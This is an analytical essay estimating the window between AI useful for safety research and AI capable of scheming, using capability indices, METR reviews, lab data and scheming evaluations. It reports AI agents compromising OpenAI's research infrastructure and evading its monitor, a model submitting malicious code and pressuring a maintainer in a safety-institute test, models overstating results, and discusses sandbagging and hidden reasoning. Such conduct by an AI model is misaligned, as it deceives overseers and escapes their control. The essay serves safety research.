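# Measuring the window between research-useful AI and AI capable of scheming: model generations, release intervals and internal lead

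## The two thresholds and the window between them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. The few companies that build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also employ people to make them safe. These people try to find out what aims a model has picked up in training, correct any that are wrong, and limit the damage a model with bad aims could do. Some of them expect the models to do much of this work. The philosopher Carlsmith notes in *AI for AI safety* that OpenAI's former "superalignment" team set out to build a roughly human-level automated safety researcher and then run it at enormous scale.

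A model capable enough to do research may also be capable enough to deceive the researchers. An AI is scheming if it pretends to share its developers' aims while covertly pursuing different ones. A scheming research assistant could produce subtly flawed safety results or hide useful ones. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn et al., 2024) includes this threat among its scenarios. The plan therefore works best if there is a window of time in which models are good enough to speed up safety research but still too weak to get away with scheming. Researchers disagree about whether this window exists.

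### How models get their abilities, and how people score them

A developer makes a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model is trained to predict each next word (or fragment of a word) in an enormous body of text from the ones before it. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but has had no practice at carrying out tasks. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This written reasoning, called the chain of thought, matters for scheming because overseers can read it.

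The usual measure of a base model is pretraining loss, which is lower the better the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average, over many words, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a loss of log 4 and does as well as someone guessing among four equally likely options. That number of options, four, is the model's perplexity, so loss is the same as log-perplexity.

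Finished models take benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and a capability index boils many benchmark results down to one number. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, sets out how it works. The score of model m on benchmark b follows

score(m, b) = σ(a_b × (C_m − d_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, d_b the benchmark's difficulty, a_b how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, and σ an S-shaped (logistic) curve running from 0 to 100%. With a_b set to 1, a model that scores 88% sits two units above the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 27% sits one unit below it, which puts them three units apart. Given enough models and enough overlapping benchmarks, a computer can search for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores at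 once. The zero and the unit are arbitrary: GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version of the index and scores 150 on the present one. Anthropic keeps its own internal version, AECI, and a figure on one scale means nothing on the other.

### Being able to scheme and being inclined to

Balesni and colleagues define scheming as the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, and they split the risk from it into a product:

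P(unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, given that it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, given that it will)

The window concerns only the factor P(can scheme). A model past the scheming threshold may have no inclination to scheme, and a model below it may have bad aims but be poor at hiding them.

Balesni and colleagues think nobody can yet base a safety plan on a model's lack of inclination to scheme, though that would be more comforting, because there is little agreement on what would count as a strong argument for it. It is easier to argue that a model is unable to scheme. Their "scheming inability" argument begins with tests in which evaluators give a model a goal and a strong incentive to scheme for it. The evaluators then check whether the model can work out that overseers with opposing goals stand in its way, and whether it can act on that by playing along and biding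 its time, by evading or disabling the oversight, or by trying to change what the overseers want. A model that cannot do this even when evaluators try hard to get its best performance is not a schemer, and its bad behaviour should be easy to catch.

The phrase "even when evaluators try hard" matters because a model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that plainly cannot scheme presumably cannot sandbag either, but evaluators cannot use that reasoning when they are testing whether the model can scheme. Balesni and colleagues suggest training the model on good performances of half the tests and then scoring it on the other half, because a model should find it hard to feign incompetence at tasks so similar to ones it has just learned to do well. This assumes that the model cannot resist the training and that the example performances came from something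 at least as capable as the model. Showing that a model cannot scheme also does not rule out damage from a model that someone has deliberately trained to plant flaws in code, because such a model does not need to work out a scheme of its own.

The tests look for three grades of scheming reasoning, which differ in how hard they are to detect. Visible reasoning appears in the model's output, where a human or another AI can easily spot it, so a model that can scheme only this way will fail as long as someone is reading the output. Obfuscated reasoning also appears in the output, but in a form that a monitor could miss, such as a code or words used in non-standard senses. Overseers cannot see hidden reasoning, either because it takes place in the model's activations or because nobody monitors the chain of thought.

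Balesni and colleagues apply the inability argument to a hypothetical agent inside an AI company. The agent prepares training data for other models and can complete, alone, tasks that would take a research engineer six to eight hours. Writing in 2024, they expected developers to have such agents by early 2026. The inability argument fails in this case because the agent does well on most tests of visible scheming reasoning, shows basic ability at obfuscated scheming reasoning, and works without constant human monitoring of its reasoning. These test results are invented, so they are not evidence about any real model. But much of the value of research agents lies in long stretches of unsupervised work, during which scheming could pass unnoticed.

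### The gap and the window

The usefulness threshold, U, is the capability level at which AI substantially speeds up research, including safety research. One candidate for how large a speedup counts as substantial comes from Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen's plan for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. According to the *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the plan's decisive phase begins when AI makes AI research labour about three times as fast. Companies have set similar thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites one from Anthropic, the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher at the company who works only remotely. The paper also criticises Anthropic for not indicating how it would measure a higher threshold, although Anthropic defined that threshold fairly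 precisely.

The scheming threshold, S, is the capability level at which an AI could scheme successfully if it were inclined to. Success depends on the AI's overseers as well as the AI itself, so better monitoring raises S and careless deployment lowers it.

Put both thresholds on one capability scale. The capability gap is D = S − U. Let t_U be the date of the first model past the usefulness threshold and t_S the date of the first model past the scheming threshold. The window is W = t_S − t_U. If frontier capability grows at a steady rate r, then

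W = D / r

Epoch AI estimates that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. (*Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's fit to its own models, which gives about 13.6 AECI points a year, but the scales differ, so the similar figures don't corroborate each other.) The following values of D are made up to illustrate the arithmetic. At 14 points a year, a gap of 28 points would make the window two years long, and a gap of 7 points would make it six months long. If D were zero, the window would be zero too. If D were −7, the window would be negative, because models that can scheme would arrive six months before models that can help much.

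The formula assumes that capability rises smoothly, but it rises in steps as new models arrive. Suppose D is 5 points and the next model is 8 points better than the last. That model could cross both thresholds at once, making W zero even though D is positive. The rate r can also change. The usefulness threshold is by definition the point at which AI starts to speed up research, including AI research, so a rate measured before that point may well be too low for the period after it.

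Lewis argues that equal steps on an index need not be equal steps in ability, because the spacing comes largely from the S-shaped curve that the index's makers assumed. This doesn't affect W, because under any rescaling that preserves order, the same models still cross the same thresholds on the same dates. But growth that looks steady on one scale can look like a burst on another, so a forecast made by dividing a guessed D by a measured r depends on the index's assumptions. Using a single scale is also a simplification, as a commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out while accepting it for a toy model. Research skill and skill at deceit are different, and D is shorthand for how far one is ahead of the other as models improve.

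The sign of D matters because it determines which models do the early safety research. If U comes first, developers can give this work to models that may make mistakes but cannot sustain a deception, and use the results to prepare for models that can. If S comes first, every assistant capable enough to be useful could also fake its results. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* treats the order as something to try to change. The research group wants to bring forward the point at which AI can fully automate safety work, relative to more dangerous milestones. One reason is that weaker models are less likely to be schemers. Another is that an AI takeover could happen before full automation of safety work is possible, though the group thinks this is unlikely.

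### Is there a window at all?

Carlsmith uses the usual name for the hopeful case, the "sweet spot", meaning a zone in which AI can radically improve safety work but cannot disempower humanity given the countermeasures in place. Better countermeasures would widen the zone by raising its upper edge, and AI labour can help build them. The lower edge may vary with the task, and helping companies or governments coordinate might require less capability than helping with technical research. I think the quantity of AI labour is the strongest consideration in favour of the hopeful case.

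Redwood Research expects that models no smarter than top human experts might run more than thirty times faster than people. Such a model could transform research through the volume of work it does, but that volume helps it much less in hiding its reasoning from a reader.

Carlsmith does not promise that the sweet spot exists or that it would last. Its upper edge is the ability to disempower humanity, which is different from the scheming threshold. A model might successfully deceive its developers for a long time while still being nowhere near able to disempower humanity, in which case the sweet spot would outlast the window. Work done after the window closes but within the sweet spot relies on control, meaning safeguards designed to hold even if the model is trying to defeat them. Balesni and colleagues imagine a case in which monitoring and human review cut the success rate of a data-poisoning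 attack from 50% to about 0.75%. The agent and the numbers are invented, but the example illustrates what a developer would have to demonstrate once it can no longer argue that its model is incapable of scheming.

Sceptics reply that good safety research and scheming both require long-range planning, an understanding of how developers train and test models, and a sense of what a reviewer will notice. Greenblatt and Larsen come close to this view. In the *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, AI becomes very useful for safety work at roughly the same point that scheming becomes a serious concern, which puts the window near zero. They describe the roadmap as a very rough draft. Redwood Research raises a stronger version of this worry about full handover, which is a higher bar than U. If AI must learn as efficiently as the best human experts before people can defer to it, then the same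 AI, trained on far more data than any human sees in a lifetime, could quickly become superhuman in many fields.

The overlap may be only partial, because successful scheming also requires abilities that ordinary research does not, especially reasoning at length where nobody can see it. A model that reasons best in a readable chain of thought could be excellent at research but very bad at scheming. Much of the disagreement about D is therefore over whether the most useful models will keep reasoning in a form people can read.

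Other researchers doubt that so much should depend on two sharp thresholds. Each new model is somewhat more capable than the last and trusted with somewhat more, and these researchers expect the tendency to act covertly to change gradually too. Models that scheme clumsily should then appear before models that scheme well, and developers can study the clumsy ones. Balesni and colleagues propose keeping the steps small by testing at regular intervals of general capability. If a new model jumps past an interval, developers would train and test extra models with less compute to fill the gap. A sudden drop or plateau on the dangerous-capability tests, while everything else improves, would then hint at sandbagging. Balesni and colleagues admit that this works only if the relevant abilities grow predictably, and the research they cite is divided on that.

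Developers may see scheming change abruptly even if models' abilities change gradually. When they catch a model scheming, they can withdraw it, train the behaviour away, or show the model that it got caught. Each response removes schemers that fail. Lasting scheming would then first appear at about S, the level where it succeeds, and the record before that might look reassuring. If models can also reliably hide their scheming from some level X, but takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level Y, developers can study only the schemers below X, which may be poor guides to the ones that matter. The gradual view is most persuasive if several models fall just short of S and developers examine each of them closely, which depends on how many models there are and how much time passes between them.

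### Why years are the wrong unit

"A window of some years" is too vague for a safety plan. Greenblatt and Larsen assume a lead of one to twelve months. Redwood Research thinks humans would need at least a few months to work out how to defer to AI safely, and guesses that after a good start the AI might need only about one further month of lead. On these timescales, a three-month window and a three-year window call for different plans. The number of new models matters as much as the number of months, because evaluators test particular models, and an argument that one model is unable to scheme does not carry over to its successor. If a two-year window contains one new model, a developer has plenty of time to study it but only one system to study, whereas ten new models would let the developer check ten times how the ability to scheme is growing, with perhaps ten weeks for each.

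## Which existing models mark the two ends of the window

To count the models in the window, we need to know which model opened it and which one closed it, but nobody can name either with confidence. The evidence on usefulness comes mostly from inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and it puts the first model past the usefulness threshold between February and September 2026. The evidence on scheming is thinner. One could argue that models from July 2026 had already crossed the scheming threshold, or that no model has crossed it yet.

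### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

The most thorough study of the usefulness end is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It then compared how fast Anthropic's AECI scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they rose over the following year.

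Scores in the later period rose 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR added other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

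Progress can double for reasons other than AI assistance, so METR also had to guess at the cause. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. METR also thinks other factors probably contributed to the first burst of acceleration in late 2025, so the bend in the curve in October 2025 is a poor date for the usefulness threshold.

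Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, on the grounds that such details could speed up other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. The removed evidence probably contains no single number that would settle the matter, because METR writes that much of it had several plausible readings and left researchers at both organisations uncertain.

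### Anthropic's own threshold

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic compared its research speed with what it would be without AI, whereas METR's baseline was an earlier period in which researchers already had some AI help. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic judged its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic also lowered its confidence in that judgement because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that the newest models score so well on them that the tests no longer register improvement.

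The private version of the report was less firm. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall acceleration might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. An estimate this close to two depends on small choices of method, so it would be a mistake to read much into which side it falls on.

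Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed this threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, whose reading is that Anthropic has already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. He also notes that Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the system card it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in late September.

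Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research Claude models do, and published the results in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It used a scale devised by Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. One level below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 broad and narrow categories, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level.

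By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90%, and did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Errors by the AI grader are unlikely to explain all of such a steep rise. It is hard to convert a share of work into a speedup. Suppose the 26% is a share of researchers' time, and that Claude's part now takes them no time. The rest would still take 74% as long as all the work used to, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the pace, Anthropic would need Claude to save researchers a lot of time on the tasks where it only collaborates.

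### What OpenAI's agents can finish

OpenAI measures whether its agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents worked fewer hours than people.

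Hours of agent work are an input, however, and OpenAI warns that research as a whole will probably speed up less than these measures suggest. Researchers still steered the agents a good deal, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

In November OpenAI published a sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). It estimated that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied a lot by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference, the software that serves finished models to users.

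The doubling since March may understate the agents' improvement, because tasks within the two-to-four-hour group may have become harder. Researchers choose what to delegate, and OpenAI found that they delegated higher-level and longer tasks as the year went on. The mix of models they used also changed over these months, so the data cannot show which OpenAI model crossed the usefulness threshold. The figures do suggest that agents were much more useful to OpenAI's researchers in the second half of 2026 than in the first.

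### Reasons to place the usefulness threshold earlier or later

Workers' own reports give some support to the view that AI became substantially useful early in 2026. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed the value of their work. The median answer ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. On one fixed wording, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. They put the change in their speed higher, at 3 times. METR expects speed to overstate value because people may use AI to finish many tasks of little value. It also gives reasons to doubt the size of all these estimates.

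Anthropic's output of code suggests a larger effect. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the true gain, because lines of code measure quantity and ignore quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated from the eightfold rise that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output, if the new code is as good as the old and standard economic assumptions hold. Some of Kwa's METR colleagues disagree. The assumption about quality matters a lot, since AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered with before.

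Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was using internally by April 2026, attracted the boldest claims. Tom's Hardware describes a recurring test in which each new Claude model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast. But optimising a given piece of code is one of the best-specified research tasks. Another claim was that Mythos Preview made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as AI helping as much as if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking, and considers a gain that large very unlikely.

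In October 2026, Epoch AI published the results of a harder test of research ability in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Even with thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent. *Bot Mutiny* reports that METR found something similar at Anthropic, where AI working entirely alone could not yet add much to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

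These results are compatible with a doubling of research speed. A researcher who supplies the ideas and leaves the coding, debugging and monitoring to agents can work much faster, even if the agents never have a good idea. Usefulness, as defined here, requires only the speedup. A lack of good ideas from agents would matter more in safety research, to the extent that it is short of ideas rather than experiments. Both models in Epoch AI's test also overstated their results in their write-ups, which is a bad sign. Epoch AI could check the write-ups against a measured gain, but many claims in safety research can't be checked that way.

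The earliest model that can reasonably be said to meet the usefulness threshold is Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It was available when METR's respondents put the gain in value at 2 times. In its May review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low, although it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. METR also criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility of a large speedup before full automation, which is the kind of speedup that defines the usefulness threshold. However, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research work that month, so the case for Opus 4.6 rests on people's impressions.

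Mythos Preview is a better candidate. It arrived during the quarter in which Anthropic's code output reached eight times its old level, and Mowshowitz notes that even the public scores can be read as showing a step change at Mythos. The latest defensible choice is Claude Opus 5.5. METR's central estimate was a doubling of speed when it finished its work at the end of October, so anyone who still denied a substantial speedup would have to set aside both that estimate and the two companies' data. This takes "substantially" to mean roughly a doubling. Greenblatt and Larsen's plan sets a stricter standard of about three times the speed. Probably no existing model has met it, because a threefold speedup is at the upper end of what METR considers possible.

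### What would show that a model can scheme

Successful scheming would go undetected, so researchers estimate the scheming threshold by testing for abilities that scheming would require. In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues published sixteen such tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. Five measured stealth, the ability to reason about oversight and get around it. Eleven measured situational awareness, a model's ability to reason about itself, its surroundings and its deployment, and to use that knowledge towards a goal. They argued that a model that fails these tests almost certainly cannot cause severe harm by scheming. None of the frontier models of the time showed a concerning level of either ability.

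This puts the models of spring 2025 below the scheming threshold with fair confidence. The argument is harder to make for later models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined that argument. Anthropic wrote another report for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found its evidence clearly presented for the most part. For its models of July 2026, Anthropic claimed only that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. The change from "very low" to "low" is in the expected direction, but it is a weak signal because the reports differ in scope.

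METR reviewed that claim in October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples omitted from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

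METR thought the July models were too limited to be very dangerous. But it was judging the risk of a catastrophe, which takes more than successful deception, so its review doesn't establish that the models were below the scheming threshold. The review is better evidence that they fell short of the upper edge of Carlsmith's sweet spot. On deception itself, METR's doubts about the methods matter more than its overall conclusion.

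### Oversight in 2026

The scheming threshold also depends on how closely developers watch. Anthropic has a system that checks what agents are about to do and can block it. In August 2026 it examined more than a billion decisions by agents and blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. People see the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000. That may be enough if the automated ranking is good, but no human would read about a capable model's worst behaviour if it ended up near the middle of the ranking.

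OpenAI's oversight had gaps in the same period. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities in it as it stood up to 21 July. OpenAI has patched the ones that affected its production systems, though METR has not verified this. OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In response, OpenAI says, it temporarily shut down its training service on 20 July and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. This shows that some agents in the summer of 2026 could defeat controls that their developers were relying on. It does not prove scheming, which also involves pretending to share the developers' aims. OpenAI also caught these agents, so they did not succeed in the sense that the scheming threshold requires.

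### Reasoning that nobody can read

One of the most informative measures of a model's ability to scheme is how much it can work out without writing down its reasoning. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (December 2025), Ryan Greenblatt had models answer mathematics problems with no chain of thought, then estimated how long a person would need for the hardest problems the models could solve half the time. The result for Claude Opus 4.5 was about three and a half minutes, and the figure had been doubling roughly every nine months. The human times were Opus 4.5's own estimates, so the exact number of minutes may be unreliable.

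If that trend has continued, the best models of late 2026 would manage about nine minutes of unwritten thinking. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks when they can write as they go. The tasks are quite different, but the contrast is large enough to support the hopeful view that the capability gap is positive, because models became useful for hours of research while they could do only minutes of unwritten thinking. The comparison doesn't show where the scheming threshold lies, because nobody knows how many minutes are enough. Such a model couldn't carry out a scheme that needs a long silent calculation, but it might manage one that needs only a series of small judgements.

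Progress in pretraining may be closing the gap. OpenAI points out that a model cannot lower its pretraining loss by writing out a chain of thought. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data and finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

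OpenAI has also published the relationship between its base models' loss and the length of task its finished models can do without a chain of thought. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers this and other evidence and finds that lower loss reliably brings more ability to work without writing out the reasoning. Anthropic has released loss figures too, and both companies are discussing oversight that goes beyond reading the chain of thought. Changes in model design could add to the effect. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, a network that passes its internal state through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before it writes a word.

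The loss of OpenAI's models over time suggests that the gap was easier to keep open before 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason in writing. This kind of progress makes a model more useful while it still writes out its plans. From GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the base models themselves improved quickly. If models get better at unwritten reasoning as their loss falls, they have been approaching the scheming threshold faster than they did when the gap was opening.

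This explanation is uncertain. Greenblatt's trend combines models from several developers, and it kept rising through years when OpenAI's loss barely moved, so loss cannot be the only cause. OpenAI measured loss on a small sample of its own code. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the sudden bend is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into units between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort comparisons with its oldest models.

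### Models that know they are in a test

Tests of scheming ability are less convincing if the model recognises them as tests. Needham and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (May 2025) by showing models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, and people would do so about 92% of the time. So the models that Phuong and colleagues judged too weak to scheme could already often tell a test from real use.

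In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute then replayed the scenario with other models and published the results in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their better behavior may reflect either better aims or a belief that they were being watched.

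Evaluation awareness is one of the abilities that a schemer would need, so its growth brings the scheming threshold closer. It also makes a low score harder to trust, because a model that recognises a test of its abilities could sandbag. General capability tests have become less informative too, because they are running out of questions that models find hard. METR's latest update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), mentions the growing difficulty of measurement in its full title.

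### The two bands

Claude Mythos 5 is the earliest defensible choice for the scheming end. It was in testing in July 2026, when METR was unsure that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk and OpenAI's monitoring had known gaps. The case for choosing it is that nobody has ruled the ability out. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5 could keep up a deception against its developers, and it did not escape notice in the institute's test. GPT-6 Astra is a more natural candidate if unwritten reasoning matters most, given its reported design and the fall in OpenAI's loss. The latest defensible answer is that no public model, including GPT-6.2 Astra, has reached the scheming end yet. That is reasonable if successful scheming takes much more than a few minutes of unwritten thought.

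| Threshold | Earliest defensible model | Latest defensible model |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) |
| Scheming | Claude Mythos 5 (in testing in July 2026) | A future model, after GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) |

The date ranges for the two ends of the window overlap from July to September 2026. If Opus 4.6 opened the window and no model can scheme yet, the window has lasted ten months so far. If Opus 5.5 was the first useful model and Mythos 5 could already scheme, the window is negative, because the ability to scheme came about two months before usefulness.

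Despite the overlap, a positive window is more likely than a negative one, because the same standard of proof should arguably apply at both ends. Someone who accepts light evidence of a model's abilities would choose Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5, which gives a window of about five months. Someone who demands strong evidence would choose Opus 5.5 and a model that doesn't exist yet, which gives a window that has lasted more than two months and is still open. The window is negative only if one demands strong evidence that AI is useful but accepts weak evidence that it can scheme. But a cautious developer has good reason to do that, because mistakenly relying on a useless assistant wastes time, while mistakenly relying on one that can scheme could corrupt the safety research.

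## What counts as a model generation

Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos 5, the earliest defensible choices for the two ends of the window, are about five months apart. Anthropic released several other models in those months, so the gap could be counted as one generation or half a dozen. "Generation" can mean at least four things: a new version name, a new base model, a fixed multiple of training compute (the amount of arithmetic used to train a model), or a fixed number of points on a capability index. For the early GPT models, all four definitions gave roughly the same count. They no longer do, so a requirement for two generations of warning in a safety plan could mean very different things depending on the definition.

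Outsiders can now test the four definitions on real models. In November 2026 Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models, 13 of them by Cotra and Denain's count. Twelve days later Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which released the loss of Claude models back to Claude 1, alongside AECI scores for both companies' models. The values below come from Kaplan's charts, as given in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

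| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
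| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

Only the shapes of the Claude and OpenAI loss curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Claude's losses look far better, but the difference is meaningless. The AECI scores do share a scale, but Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration, which probably favors Claude a little.

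### Version names

Model names are the easiest thing to count because companies announce them. One dataset behind Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* includes only main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, not minor variants. Another includes a model only if it beat every earlier model when it came out.

However, a company can give a model any number it likes. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet are evenly spaced by name, but the first step added 2.9 AECI points and the second added 7.6. Names can also differ between sources. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) lists the middle model as a second Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dated October 2024, so anyone counting generations by name from that list would find one fewer.

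Version numbers are also a poor guide to the order of models. Anthropic makes Claude in several sizes, and Fable 5.2 scores higher than Opus 5.5 because it has a larger and stronger base model. According to 机器之心, these two models entered the later stages of training in the same batch as Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. If models from the same training batch count as one generation, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 belong to the same generation.

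OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a new whole version number, but the programmer Simon Willison notes that it scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. It was much better at security work, scoring 100% on ExploitBench, compared with Sol's 78.5%. Whether GPT-6 Astra counts as a new generation therefore depends on which uses or risks one is concerned with.

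Epoch AI's stricter rule, which counts only models that were the best on release, avoids some of these problems. It would exclude Claude Opus 4.7, for example, which came out after Mythos Preview and scored lower. But it would count a model that beat the previous record by half a point as a full generation.

### New base models

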